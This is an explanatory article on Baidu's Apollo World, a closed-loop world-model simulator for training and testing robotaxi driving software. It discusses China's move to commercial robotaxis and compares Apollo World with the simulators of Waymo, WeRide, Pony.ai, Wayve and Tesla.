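# Baidu's Apollo World and China's move to commercial robotaxis

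## What did Baidu announce on 3 November 2026?

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, presented Apollo World, a computer simulation of city traffic, at its AI Day in Shenzhen on 3 November 2026. The simulation is meant to train and test the software that drives Baidu's robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying or invited passengers on demand. Baidu says it already uses Apollo World to test and validate its ride service, Apollo Go, as the service enters more markets.

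Baidu, best known for its search engine, has a self-driving unit called Apollo. Apollo's ride-hailing service, Apollo Go (萝卜快跑 in Chinese), opened in 2021, according to slides by Pan (2021), a general manager at Apollo's American arm. Apollo Go is the largest robotaxi operator in China, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), and its rivals include the Chinese developers WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta.

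Liang Wang, chief architect of Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group, and Ze Yang, who leads the group's work on world models, introduced Apollo World in Shenzhen. Apollo World is a world model, a term also used for some AI video generators, and Wang wanted to distinguish it from them. He said a world model is "not a painter that generates videos, but an examiner of ...", according to Lucia's report for the news site TechNode, *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (2026). Yang stressed that the system can test a car over a whole trip, not only a single manoeuvre. Baidu also proposed criteria for judging world models and claimed that Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day.

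On 28 October, TechNode's *Baidu reportedly developing world model as autonomous-driving ambitions expand* (2026) had already relayed a Chinese press report that Baidu was building such a model and would soon share its progress. Baidu was also already using the system internally, so "disclosed" is probably the right verb in *百度首次披露Apollo World具身世界模型*, where 可杨 (2026) wrote that Baidu disclosed it for the first time on 3 November. Baidu said the underlying technology could extend to robots, but neither Reuters nor Lucia mentions an outside customer.

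Reports differ slightly on how Baidu already uses Apollo World. Reuters wrote that Baidu is using it to train the Apollo Go fleet, which involves changing the driving software, while Lucia and 可杨 wrote only of testing and validating that software. Baidu seems to intend both. *Baidu Unveils Apollo World, a World Model* (Sia, 2026) describes a cycle in which engineers use the results of virtual tests to develop the car's software further.

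Baidu launched a simulator. The reports by Reuters, Lucia and Sia contain no new target for fleet size, no new vehicle and no plan for further cities, although people often sum up the news as Baidu's "robotaxi plans". Lucia does list foreign markets, but only as background on where Apollo Go already operates, tests or is expanding. *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* (Seyfferth, 2026) adds that 100 robotaxis already on the road use a new architecture. In May 2024, by contrast, Apollo used a similar event in Wuhan to launch both a driving model and a new generation of vehicle (Gasgoo, *Baidu Apollo launches Apollo ADFM large model, sixth-gen unmanned Robotaxi*, 2024).

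### One ride, step by step

Most of this industry's vocabulary comes up in a single trip. Suppose a woman in Wuhan, one of the cities where Apollo Go runs, orders a car to take her home from work. As with any taxi order, the system accepts the request, and the car drives to the pick-up point, carries her home and drops her off, but with nobody in the driver's seat.

That makes it a Level 4 service. The industry scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere a person could. At Level 2, which many private cars now offer, the software steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and step in. At Level 4, the car drives without human takeover, but only within a defined area and set of conditions. If the woman lived in a village outside that area, Apollo Go would not offer her the trip. A Level 4 vehicle also needs backups for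 its failures, because nobody in the car is there to take over. The carmaker XPENG, for example, fits its robotaxis with an independent system that monitors the main one and intervenes when necessary.

During testing, a robotaxi carries a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car and can take over. A car without one is fully driverless. Lucia reports that Apollo Go's operations in mainland China are now entirely fully driverless, so the woman in Wuhan will ride without a safety driver. Baidu still employs safety drivers for testing. Yang said that each new version of the driving software covers an average of more than 700,000 kilometres on real roads with a safety driver aboard. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that Baidu releases a version to passengers only if no dangerous situation has come up in that distance.

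If the car comes up behind a lorry unloading in its lane and the software finds no way round that it rates as safe, the car can request remote assistance. Staff in a control centre then view the scene through the car's sensors and help it continue. "Fully driverless" therefore means that there is no safety driver in the car, though people elsewhere may still be involved in the trip. Outsiders would especially like to know how often staff have to help in any such service.

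The car perceives the lorry with two main kinds of sensor. Cameras pick up colour and detail, such as a traffic light or a police officer's hand signal. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Baidu combines the two, and Yang told TechNode that this gives the system more information than vision alone. The industry disagrees about whether lidar is necessary. XPENG has left it out of its robotaxis, and John Ma, one of the company's research heads, says cameras are enough for driving.

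Software then has to turn camera images and lidar points into steering, acceleration and braking. For most of the past decade, developers did this with a chain of separate modules. When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, a perception module labels the shape as a person, a prediction module estimates where that person will be in two seconds, and a planning module decides whether to brake. Wang criticises this design for relying heavily on hand-written rules and for letting errors compound along the chain. If the perception module mislabels the pedestrian as a post, the prediction module will predict that it stays still, and the planning module will not slow the car.

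An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules with one trained network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Apollo Go's driving system is of this type, according to 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026). Engineers cannot check intermediate steps in a single large network the way they can inspect each module's output in a chain. Wang described end-to-end models as less predictable and gave this as a reason for virtual testing, which Baidu wants to use to catch such a model's mistakes before it drives a large fleet.

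Gao's *Building Generalizable World Models for Autonomous Driving* defines a world model as a substitute for the real world that predicts the future from previous states and actions. The actions matter because they let the model predict different outcomes for the same scene, whereas even a lifelike video can show only one. For example, if a pedestrian is at the kerb and the car brakes, the model might predict that she crosses. If the car keeps its speed, the model should predict that she waits.

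China Daily (2025) reported that some carmakers were investing in world models to improve how the vehicle itself perceives, predicts and acts. Apollo World instead works outside the car, supplying artificial camera images and lidar points to the same end-to-end system that would drive the woman home. Baidu can therefore simulate her trip, or thousands of variations on it, without a car or a passenger.

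### What "commercial" can mean

On 3 December, Lucia (2026) wrote in *China's robotaxi push puts its business models to a new test* that China's robotaxi industry is moving from trials to commercial deployment, with some companies looking at overseas markets. She opened with three events from November, beginning with Baidu's unveiling of Apollo World. Less than two weeks later, Pony.ai and Toyota began a fully driverless service in Guangzhou with the bZ4X, an electric Toyota. On 25 November, XPENG announced that it had approval for Level 4 demonstrations in the same city and had begun to carry passengers in tests without a safety driver.

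Apollo World is a simulator, so it contributes only indirectly to China's move to commercial robotaxis. A company with one test district can drive hundreds of thousands of kilometres for every new version of its software. Gasgoo's account of the Shenzhen event adds that each new city or enlarged zone requires a fresh round of validation, and at that point road testing limits how fast the business can spread. Baidu's investment in a simulator is good evidence that it wants to run robotaxis in many places, but not that it already does. Wang told the audience that driverless driving has yet to reach large scale because no developer has combined absolute safety, a human-like driving style and coverage of every kind of city and road.

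The other two events did put passengers into cars. Companies and journalists use "commercial deployment" for three different achievements, so whether these events qualify depends on which one is meant.

Sometimes "commercial" means that the operator charges fares. A fare shows that the authorities let the company take money and that some people will pay. It doesn't show whether the car runs without a safety driver, because a company can charge for rides either way.

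Sometimes "commercial" means that the safety driver has been removed. This is the technical milestone and also an economic one, because a robotaxi with an employee in it has the wage bill of an ordinary taxi plus the cost of sensors and computers. But a company can run fully driverless cars for free, or for invited guests.

And sometimes it means the business makes a profit. A service can charge every passenger and employ no safety drivers but still lose money if the cars, control centre and research cost more than the fares bring in.

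Three reports describe the Guangzhou launch of 16 November in three different ways. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026) calls it "pilot operations". 陈 (2026), in *小马智行与丰田量产Robotaxi广州接单 L4自动驾驶加速运营落地*, uses 示范运营, or "demonstration operation". Schock (2026), in *Pony.ai und Toyota starten bZ4X-Robotaxi in Guangzhou*, cites another news site for Pony.ai's own term, a fully driverless commercial service. All three descriptions can be true at once. The cars have no safety driver, and members of the public can hail them through Pony.ai's app, so the service goes beyond a closed test. Schock places it in a single district, Nansha, and notes that neither the price of a ride nor the number of cars in Guangzhou is public. Pony.ai and Toyota aim to have about 1,000 of these vehicles in large Chinese cities but have not published a timetable. On this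 evidence, the service is commercial in the sense that it runs without drivers, and perhaps also in the sense that it charges fares, but people outside the companies cannot judge its scale.

XPENG is at an earlier stage. It named its service YOYO on 8 October and opened registration to people with an invitation code, TechNode's *XPENG names robotaxi service YOYO and opens invitation-based registration in China* (2026) reported. On 26 October it announced its permit for demonstration operations across Guangzhou. Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026) presents this as a shift from testing the technology to testing the business model. On 25 November XPENG moved to an empty driver's seat; earlier tests had a safety driver, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣* (2026).

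Even so, access is still by invitation. XPENG plans to begin driverless demonstration operations in some areas only at the end of 2026, and a purpose-built vehicle, the YOYO-01, is due in 2027. XPENG does not intend to run fleets itself. Partners will operate the service with its vehicles and software, according to 每日经济新闻's *何小鹏：小鹏首款Robotaxi定制车型YOYO-01将于2027年发布* (2026). XPENG has achieved driverless operation in tests, but does not yet have a paid service open to the general public. Lucia's article later describes YOYO as being in a limited demonstration phase. "From trials to commercial deployment" fairly describes XPENG's goal, but its November rides were still trials.

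The word "commercial" fits least well if it means profitable. Pony.ai and WeRide earn growing revenue from robotaxis, but both reported a net loss for the third quarter of 2026. Baidu does not publish separate earnings for Apollo Go. It claims only that the service has broken even in one market, before counting company-wide costs such as research.

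## How does Apollo World work?

Apollo World generates a street scene and lets Apollo Go's driving software steer a virtual car through it. Engineers call this closed-loop simulation because each move the car makes changes the scene, and the software then responds to the changed scene. Developers have tested driverless cars in simulators for more than a decade, and Baidu says Apollo World fixes the shortcomings of the older ones.

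### Recorded traffic and rule-driven traffic

One older method is log replay. A car with sensors records everything around it on a real drive, and engineers later play the recording to a new version of the driving software. The recorded traffic is real, but it can't react to anything the new software does. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026) relays Wang's example of an update that makes the car change lanes a second earlier than the car in the recording did. Nearby drivers would adjust on a real road, but in the replay they keep to their old paths. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, so the virtual car may now be where a recorded van is about to go. The replay then ends in a crash that a real van driver would probably have avoided, and the engineers learn nothing about the update.

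The camera images go wrong as well, because the cameras filmed the street only from where the original car drove, so there is no footage from another lane.

Log replay is still useful for some jobs, such as checking whether a new version of the software recognises every pedestrian in last year's footage. It is poor at testing driving decisions, because engineers mostly want to know what happens when the software decides differently than it did in the recording, and the recording can't show that.

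Developers can also fill a simulator with cars that follow hand-written rules. One rule might keep each virtual car two seconds behind the one in front, and another might let it join a main road only when there is a four-second gap. These cars do react, but according to 机器之心, preset rules can hardly cover the variety of encounters on an open road. Engineers can write rules only for behaviour they have thought of, and they might overlook, for example, that a real driver at a junction may creep forward to see whether anyone lets him in, lose his nerve and stop, then go after all.

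Engineers often test a particular danger by scripting it, so that a car cuts in or a pedestrian steps out at a set moment. DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a column that favours Baidu, compares this to an exam for which the candidate has seen the script. According to 钛媒体's *世界模型变天了*, Baidu calls software trained this way 背板大师, a phrase that draws on gaming slang for a player who has memorised the level.

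### One turn of the loop

To simulate the Wuhan woman's ride home, an engineer picks a starting point and a destination in the virtual city. From there, 机器之心 describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Apollo World sends the driving software camera images and a cloud of lidar points, as the sensors would record them from the virtual car's position.
2. The driving software processes this data as it would on a real street, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands.
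3. Apollo World combines those commands with the current scene and predicts the next moment: where the virtual car has moved to, and what the vehicles and pedestrians around it have done.
4. It generates new images and lidar points for the changed scene, and the cycle starts again.

The driving software in this loop is Baidu's end-to-end model, which only some of Apollo Go's cars use so far. Baidu is gradually replacing its older system, according to *百度无人车搞出“黑客帝国”！世界模型实时推演全局，跑一天抵三年* (2026), from the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, puts the end-to-end system's fully driverless distance at more than a million kilometres. Apollo Go as a whole has covered more than 240 million kilometres without a safety driver, so the older system presumably drove most of that. Baidu therefore has much less road experience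 with the software it is testing in Apollo World than the company's totals suggest.

Baidu doesn't seem to have published a formula for Apollo World. But 机器之心 calls the underlying model "causal" and "autoregressive", and a model of that kind has a standard mathematical form. Two lines are enough, one for the driving software and one for the simulator:

aₜ = π(o₀, …, oₜ)

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ | s₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, c)

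The letter t counts the steps of the simulation. The state sₜ is the scene at step t, which covers the road and the position and speed of everyone on it. The observation oₜ is the set of camera images and lidar points that the virtual car receives, and the action aₜ is the car's steering, throttle and braking. The first line means that the driving software, π, works out the action from the observations so far. In the second line, p stands for probability, the upright bar means "given", and c stands for the conditions the engineers set for the run, such as rain or heavy traffic. The line gives the probability of each possible next state and its matching sensor data, given everything that has happened so far, the car's latest action and those conditions. The simulator picks one of these outcomes, adds it to the history and moves to the next step.

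The driving software never receives s, the list of road users and their positions. It has to work these out from the images and lidar points, as it would on real roads in Wuhan.

"Autoregressive" means that the model's earlier outputs become its later inputs. "Causal" means that each step depends only on earlier steps. Some video generators instead produce a whole clip at once, so the end can influence the beginning. A driving simulator can't do this, because the driving software determines the car's later moves only as the simulation runs. *Xiaomi Auto WorldModel*, a technical report by the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi's world-model team, describes training a generator bidirectionally, with information from both earlier and later frames, and then fine-tuning it to be causal. Baidu has not said whether it did the same.

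A model that is causal in this technical sense can still get cause and effect wrong. A cautiously driven car often brakes when a pedestrian looks about to step off the kerb, so in recordings, braking often comes just before somebody crosses. A model could learn from this that braking makes people step into the road. Its predictions would still run forwards in time, but they would show pedestrians stepping out whenever a car slowed down.

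Each turn of the loop also has to be fast. NetEase reports that Baidu speeds up the model partly through knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a faster model to reproduce the outputs of a slower one. The faster model is usually less accurate, though how much accuracy Apollo World loses is not public.

### The car at the elevated road

In Baidu's main example, a robotaxi is approaching the entrance to an elevated road while a car on a side road is about to join the main road. If the robotaxi takes the elevated road, it leaves enough room and the other car merges. If it stays on the surface road, it takes up that room, and the other car slows to a stop and waits.

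Log replay can't produce both outcomes from one recording, because the other car's path is already in the file. Suppose Baidu had recorded one real drive in which the robotaxi took the elevated road, and another in which it stayed below. Engineers then play each recording to software that may choose either route:

| Simulation | Robotaxi takes the elevated road | Robotaxi stays on the surface road |
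|---|---|---|
| Replay of the drive on the elevated road | The other car merges | The other car merges into the robotaxi's path |
| Replay of the drive on the surface road | The other car waits, although the road is clear | The other car waits |
| Apollo World | The other car merges | The other car waits |

Each recording works for only one choice by the robotaxi. In the top row, changing the route causes a false alarm, because the other driver would have seen the robotaxi and stopped. The error in the middle row is easier to miss. The other car stays put for no reason, so the robotaxi drives off without trouble and the software passes without having to handle a merging car.

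The probability that the other car merges should depend on aₜ, but in a replay it is fixed at 1 or 0, whatever the robotaxi does.

The example doesn't show an advantage over rule-driven traffic, because a simulated car following a rule such as "merge if there is a four-second gap" would also merge in one case and wait in the other. To show an advantage, Baidu would need a harder case, perhaps one where two drivers both hesitate and then both go, and evidence that Apollo World's drivers do this about as often as real ones.

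### Drivers, sensors and whole trips

DoNews names three core abilities that Baidu built into the system. One is that each road user in the virtual city, whether a driver, cyclist or pedestrian, is an agent, meaning software that has its own goal and responds to what others do. An agent at the elevated road might have the goal of reaching the main road, and it adjusts its speed to the gap it finds. According to 机器之心, Baidu models the robotaxi and its neighbours jointly, so a move by one changes the prediction for the others. If the robotaxi brakes, the car behind it may pull out, which may make a cyclist in the next lane slow down.

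The value of such a test depends on how the agents behave. If they always give way, software that pushes in at every junction will score well in simulation but frighten people on real roads in Wuhan. If they are much more aggressive than local drivers, the software may learn to wait for gaps that never come. Baidu has not published what the agents' behaviour is based on, though recordings of real traffic are the obvious source.

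The system also has to generate camera images and lidar points that agree, an aim 机器之心 describes as letting different sensors "see" the same future. If the simulator drew a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in the image but put her lidar points at 17 metres, the driving software would receive contradictory data of a kind that real sensors seldom produce. In training, it might learn to rely too little on one of its sensors. Keeping the two consistent is demanding because they must match for every object at every step, including objects half hidden behind a bus.

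Finally, the whole trips that Yang stressed in Shenzhen include accepting an order, picking up the passenger and dropping her off. 网易 notes that a real trip may last 20 or 30 minutes and pass through dozens of junctions, and that an early decision can affect what comes later. If the software lets three cars in ahead of it on the way to the woman's home, it might miss a green light, reach the next junction in heavier traffic and find no room to change lanes before its turn. Short clips of each junction wouldn't show how one event led to the next.

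Baidu showed simulated drives on Binhai Avenue in Shenzhen and near Hong Kong's airport, with several cars setting off from the same point for different destinations. Apollo Go is testing driverless cars on the airport island, on a route with roundabouts and give-way junctions, according to DoNews, so simulating that area has a practical use. Hong Kong is the first place where the service has tested in traffic that drives on the left. Several virtual cars can run at the same time, which helps explain Baidu's figure of up to 100,000 simulated kilometres a day.

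### Changing the traffic and the weather

Engineers can set traffic in the virtual city to sparse, moderate or dense, and make other drivers more cautious or more aggressive. They can also change the surroundings while keeping the road roughly the same shape. 机器之心 lists a rainforest, a desert, a coast, a tunnel, a snowy forest and a road under the northern lights. Combining the three traffic densities, two driving styles and six surroundings gives at least 36 versions of one route.

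The traffic settings are probably more useful for Apollo Go, because far more of its passengers will ride at rush hour than under the northern lights. Unusual scenery still helps test whether the software recognises a lane or a pedestrian in light and colours it has rarely encountered.

Snow also affects how a car handles, but the available accounts give little detail on this. 机器之心 says that the light, the weather and the sensor signals change with the scenery, but doesn't mention grip. If the snowy forest only looks different, it tests the cameras but not stopping, the hardest part of driving on snow.

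These controls also help engineers investigate mistakes. If the driving software misjudges a scene, they can rerun the scene from the same starting conditions and change what the nearby cars do, according to 网易. They couldn't recreate the same traffic on a real street. At the elevated road, for instance, they could repeat the approach with a patient driver on the side road and then with an impatient one. If the software fails only with the impatient driver, they know to examine how it responds to that driver's behavior.

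### The "2+3" criteria

Baidu judges world models by criteria it calls "2+3". A system must have causality and interactivity to count as a world model, and Baidu then measures its quality by physical accuracy, persistence and real-time response. *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) and 东方财富网 both give Baidu's definitions of these criteria.

**Causality** means that the model generates each moment using only the past and present. If a traffic cone slides into the road, a generator that composes the whole clip at once might show the car in front slowing down before the cone has moved, because the end of the clip has influenced the beginning. The clip could still look natural, and driving software trained on it might learn to rely on a warning that doesn't exist in real traffic.

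**Interactivity** means that an outside action changes what happens next. Log replay lacks this because recorded cars can't react. If the robotaxi brakes hard, a recorded car behind it keeps its original speed and passes through it.

**Physical accuracy** covers how reliably the simulated world follows real physical laws, and whether skills learned in the simulator still work on the road. 机器之心 gives longer braking distances in rain as an example. The textbook formula for the stopping distance of a car braking as hard as its tyres allow is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). At 50 km/h, a car stops in about 14 metres on a dry road, where μ is typically 0.7, and about 25 metres on a wet one, where it is typically 0.4. Software trained in a simulator that showed rain but kept the dry value would learn to start braking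 about 11 metres too late.

**Persistence** is the ability to run for a long time without objects vanishing or drifting. A van that passes behind a bus should come out on the other side as the same van. Long trips make this difficult because an autoregressive model builds each step on its own earlier output, including the errors. Baidu has not published the length of a step, but at 30 steps a second, a 20-minute trip would have 36,000 of them. An error that moved a parked car one millimetre in the same direction at each step would move it 36 metres by the end of the trip.

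**Real-time response** means that the model produces its output with little delay, and that the delay doesn't grow as the scene becomes more complex. Wang said that a driverless car's safety decisions have to fit within 1/30 of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres in that time. If the software took half a second, the car would travel about seven metres before it began to brake. To explain the limit, Wang showed cases that included a child darting across the road and an arguing couple who suddenly lie down in the car's blind spot, according to Gasgoo.

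The 1/30-second limit applies to the driving software. A simulator could in principle pause its clock while it calculates the next scene, which would make the test slower but still valid. Accordingly, Baidu's definition gives efficient testing as the benefit of a fast model. A simulator that handles an empty road quickly but becomes very slow at a crowded crossing would be a problem, because engineers would be tempted to run fewer crowded scenes, the ones they most need.

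The criteria are sensible, but they favour the kind of system Baidu has built. They are also easier to meet than they seem. An old simulator with rule-driven traffic would meet both basic requirements, because it works out each moment from the one before and its cars respond to the robotaxi. Apollo World's performance on the three further attributes should set it apart, but the definitions that Sia and 东方财富网 report give no pass marks for these, such as a maximum drift per minute or an allowed error in braking distance.

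### What Baidu has not disclosed

Lucia reports that Baidu trained Apollo World on more than one billion "high-value" frames. They likely came from Apollo Go's cars, since Sia writes that Apollo World uses real driving data to pick out the scenarios most worth testing. How much driving the frames cover depends on what Baidu counts as a frame. If one frame is one moment of driving, and the recordings run at 30 frames a second, a billion frames amount to about 9,300 hours. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 280,000 kilometres, less than a thousandth of the 350 million that Apollo Go's cars have driven autonomously. If Baidu counts each camera's picture separately, the frames cover even less driving.

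Using a small, well-chosen share of frames may be the right approach, since most driving is uneventful. But a model that learned mainly from near misses could make its virtual drivers more erratic than real ones, and Baidu has not explained how it decides which frames have high value.

Baidu does not appear to have published a technical paper on Apollo World, and press accounts don't give the model's size or the computing power needed to train and run it. Other developers have disclosed more. Xiaomi has published a technical report. An article in 钛媒体 reports that Huawei's cloud division released the trained weights and code of a world model for robots in November. It also reports that GR00T 2, a robot model from the chipmaker Nvidia, has about two billion parameters and was trained on more than 430,000 hours of data. Such figures at least let outsiders compare systems. Outsiders can't estimate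 what a simulated kilometre costs in Apollo World, although Baidu promotes the system partly as a way to save money on road tests.

It is also unclear how Baidu separates training from testing, since it uses Apollo World for both. If the driving software trains on the same scenes that Baidu later tests it on, it can do well by memorising them, which is the fault Baidu finds in older simulators. The usual safeguard is to reserve some scenes for testing. Baidu may well do this, but it hasn't said so.

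The most important gap is the lack of published tests of how closely the simulator matches real streets. In a simple test, engineers could take a real drive that Apollo World had never trained on, start the simulator from its first few seconds, have the virtual car repeat what the real one did, and compare the simulated traffic with the real traffic. Over thousands of drives, cars in the simulator should merge, wait and brake about as often as the real ones did. To test the simulated sensors, engineers could give the driving software a real image and a generated image of the same scene and check whether it makes the same decision for both.

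钛媒体 points out that Baidu's own data are so far the only evidence that Apollo World meets the five criteria. The article then quotes Apollo Go's totals of 28 cities, 23 million trips and 350 million kilometres, which measure how much real driving Baidu can draw on, not how well the simulator reproduces it.

There is also no agreed outside standard for evaluating world models. On 24 November the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published an evaluation with 158 measures for AI that deals with the physical world. Kling 4.0 ranked first among 16 world models with a score of 53.32, and the institute found weaknesses in how such models handle space, physical laws and cause and effect. 钛媒体's summary of the results doesn't include a score for Apollo World.

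## How does it differ from other companies' driving simulators?

Several developers had similar systems before Baidu showed Apollo World. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has one, and so do Baidu's Chinese rivals WeRide and Pony.ai. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, and the carmaker Tesla have also built simulators that generate street scenes. Apollo World therefore shares closed-loop simulation with other systems, and they differ mainly in where their scenes come from, which sensors they imitate and what each company has chosen to show.

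### Six systems side by side

Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. It presented the simulator in a blog post, *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026), on 6 February, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). *WeRide Genesis simulation model combines physical and generative AI* (James, 2026) reports that WeRide had launched its simulator, GENESIS, nine days earlier. The dateline of WeRide's own announcement (WeRide, 2025) gives the wrong year.

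Pony.ai has been building PonyWorld since 2020, according to its blog post *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, and unveiled version 2.0 in April 2026. Wayve's current model is GAIA-3, which James described in December 2025 in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. The technical report on its predecessor, *GAIA-2* (2025), gives more detail about the inputs.

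Tesla doesn't appear to have published a paper on its simulator. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, gave a talk on the company's driving system in October 2025, recorded in WDFM-AD's *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). The simulator details below come from summaries by Merritt and Longport.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Do other road users react? | Length of a stable run | Published accuracy tests |
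|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo World (Baidu, November 2026) | Driving commands, traffic settings, surroundings | Camera images and lidar | Yes | Whole trips, but no stability figures | None |
| Waymo World Model (February 2026) | Text, driving actions, scene layout, ordinary video | Camera images and lidar | Probably; engineers can also set their behaviour | "Longer scenes", but no duration | None |
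| GENESIS (WeRide, January 2026) | Real and invented scenarios, driving actions | Camera images and lidar | Yes | Not published | None |
| PonyWorld 2.0 (Pony.ai, April 2026) | Edited recordings, generated scenes, driving actions | Not published | Yes | Not published | None |
| GAIA-3 (Wayve, December 2025) | For GAIA-2: the car's motion, other road users, weather, road layout | Video; several cameras in GAIA-2 | Wayve claimed this for GAIA-1 | Not published | Fivefold fall in rejected tests |
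| Tesla's simulator (October 2025) | Driving actions, added hazards, past failures | Video from several cameras | Not clear | Not published | None |

A system may have an ability that is listed as "Not published." For example, Pony.ai's driving software is an end-to-end model, so its simulator presumably produces sensor data of some kind.

### Recorded streets and invented ones

Many simulators fall between log replay and a fully generated world. Engineers use recordings of a real street to reconstruct it as a 3D scene, then move a virtual car around in it. NVIDIA says this method allows photorealistic "what-if" tests. But *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a paper on the company's world model, points out that the recordings limit these reconstructions, which handle new or highly dynamic scenes poorly. The paper proposes a generative model to address this.

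In a Waymo demonstration, engineers send the virtual car along the route of a recorded drive and then along a completely different one. A reconstruction of the drive breaks down visually when the new route strays too far from what the cameras filmed, but Waymo's model fills in the missing parts.

The things a model can plausibly fill in depend on its training data. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to turn that knowledge into lidar data as well as images. This lets Waymo simulate things its cars have never encountered, such as a lion or a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Baidu's billion training frames probably came from Apollo Go's cars, and the company hasn't said whether it also started from a general video model. If it didn't, Apollo World may be weaker on objects that those cars have never recorded.

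Pony.ai combines these approaches. Its engineers label and index recordings from the fleet, reconstruct selected encounters and edit the positions and paths of the people in them. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) says one encounter at a junction can become hundreds or thousands of training scenarios this way. For extreme weather and rare road users, Pony.ai uses generative models that also draw on data from the internet.

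A model that invents scenes can produce a street that looks convincing but behaves in ways no real street would. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar data, which it says gives the "highest degree of realism and factuality" because the scene existed. A developer therefore has reason to use recordings for accuracy and generated scenes for variety.

### Matching the car's sensors

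Apollo World, Waymo's model and GENESIS all produce lidar data. Tesla's simulator produces only video, which is enough for Tesla because its driving software works from camera images, as KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) explains. Baidu couldn't test Apollo Go's software properly with a video-only simulator, because that software also relies on lidar.

### How other drivers respond

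WeRide addresses unresponsive traffic with a module called AI Agents, which models drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. WeRide's engineers want it to go beyond an "average" road user and include, for example, people who cut abruptly into the robotaxi's lane. Baidu describes the agents in Apollo World in very similar terms.

WeRide's launch material includes three animations of a car facing oncoming traffic. In the first, the car runs the old driving software and hesitates until everyone has passed. In the second, it runs the new software without AI Agents and crashes. In the third, it runs the new software with AI Agents and gets through safely and quickly. WeRide says this is because the car anticipates what the other drivers intend. But the simulated drivers could also be giving way more readily than real ones would, and the animations don't rule that out. Baidu's elevated-road example has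 the same weakness.

Pony.ai calls interaction the "critical" part of a world model. If the robotaxi starts to merge, the driver in the next lane might yield, speed up, hesitate or hold their ground, and the simulator needs to reproduce all four responses. Pony.ai also argues that recordings of human drivers are not enough to teach it this, since people may respond differently to a robotaxi than to another person. The argument is plausible, but it would also favour companies with driverless fleets, including Pony.ai itself, Baidu and Waymo. Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles (about 320 million kilometres) by February.

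Waymo is less explicit about whether the other road users in its simulations respond to the car. Engineers can set those road users' behaviour directly, which is useful for staging a particular danger but doesn't show that they react to what the car does. But Waymo also wants to use the model to test whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding, which makes sense only if the other driver in the simulation can respond to the bolder move.

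Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in 2023 that GAIA-1, the first model in the series, offered control over how other road users react to the car, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. GAIA-2 takes the configuration of other road users as an input. If engineers fix a van's whole path in advance, the van can't react to the car, however realistic the video is. Tesla's testers can add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, but adding a hazard likewise doesn't show what happens afterwards.

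### Learning inside the simulator

Companies also differ in how their driving software learns from virtual trips. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries an action, receives a score and gradually favours actions that score well. This takes a great many attempts. To learn when to brake for a pedestrian, the software may have to brake too late, too early and too hard repeatedly.

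Pony.ai supplements this with what it calls a differentiable world model. The software can then calculate how the score R would change if it altered its action a slightly:

a_new = a + η · ∂R/∂a

The fraction ∂R/∂a is the slope of the score with respect to the action, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If slightly harder braking would raise the score, the slope is positive, and the software brakes harder next time without having to discover this by guessing. Pony.ai says the method makes training about ten times as efficient. The company still uses ordinary reinforcement learning for complex situations that are hard to model explicitly.

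The shortcut makes the simulator's accuracy more important, because the software will learn from the simulator's errors just as efficiently. Baidu says Apollo World also trains Apollo Go's software, but hasn't said which learning method it uses.

### Run length, speed and accuracy

Long simulations are a common difficulty. Waymo says they are harder to compute and to keep stable. It built a more efficient version of its model for longer scenes but doesn't say how long they can last. Genie 3, the model Waymo adapted, can keep a scene consistent for several minutes at 24 frames per second, according to China Daily. That is well short of a 20-minute taxi ride, although Waymo's version may do better.

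Figures for simulated driving are hard to compare. Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026) equates Apollo World's 100,000 kilometres a day with about three years of continuous driving by a real test car. That is only 91 kilometres a day for the real car, or about three hours of driving at 30 km/h. Longport credits Tesla's simulator with the equivalent of 500 years of human driving experience in a day. How that compares with Baidu's figure depends on how far a person is assumed to drive in a year.

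None of the six companies has published a full comparison between its simulator and real streets. WeRide's claim of "centimeter-level fidelity" concerns how closely the virtual world matches the shape of the real one. A simulator could place every kerb correctly and still have simulated drivers who merge less aggressively than real ones. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

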